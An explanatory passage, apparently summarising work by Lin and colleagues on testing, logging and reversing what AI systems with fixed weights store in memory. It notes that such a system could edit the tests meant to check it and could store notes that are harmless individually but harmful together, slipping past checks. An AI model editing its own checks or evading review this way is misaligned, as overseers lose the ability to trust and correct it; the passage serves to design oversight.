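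As a precaution, Lin and colleagues propose a design in which the system saves an update only if it passes automatic tests or a person approves it, and keeps a log so that people can reverse the change later. These checks would catch many faulty programs, but they are less effective against notes that are harmless individually but harmful together. The tests also need protection, because the system can edit them in this design.

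A developer can also repeat the release tests on systems that have been in use, but this is difficult because each customer's system may have a different memory. Lin and colleagues see an advantage in systems that learn locally without sending private data to the developer, but the same privacy prevents the developer from seeing what a system has learned. Customers might have to run the tests themselves, at regular intervals and after any large change to the memory.

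Fixed weights make it easier to test and undo what a system has learned. A tester can copy the system, empty one copy's memory and give both copies the same tests. Any consistent difference must come from what the system has stored. If the memory turns out to be harmful, the operator can restore an earlier version.
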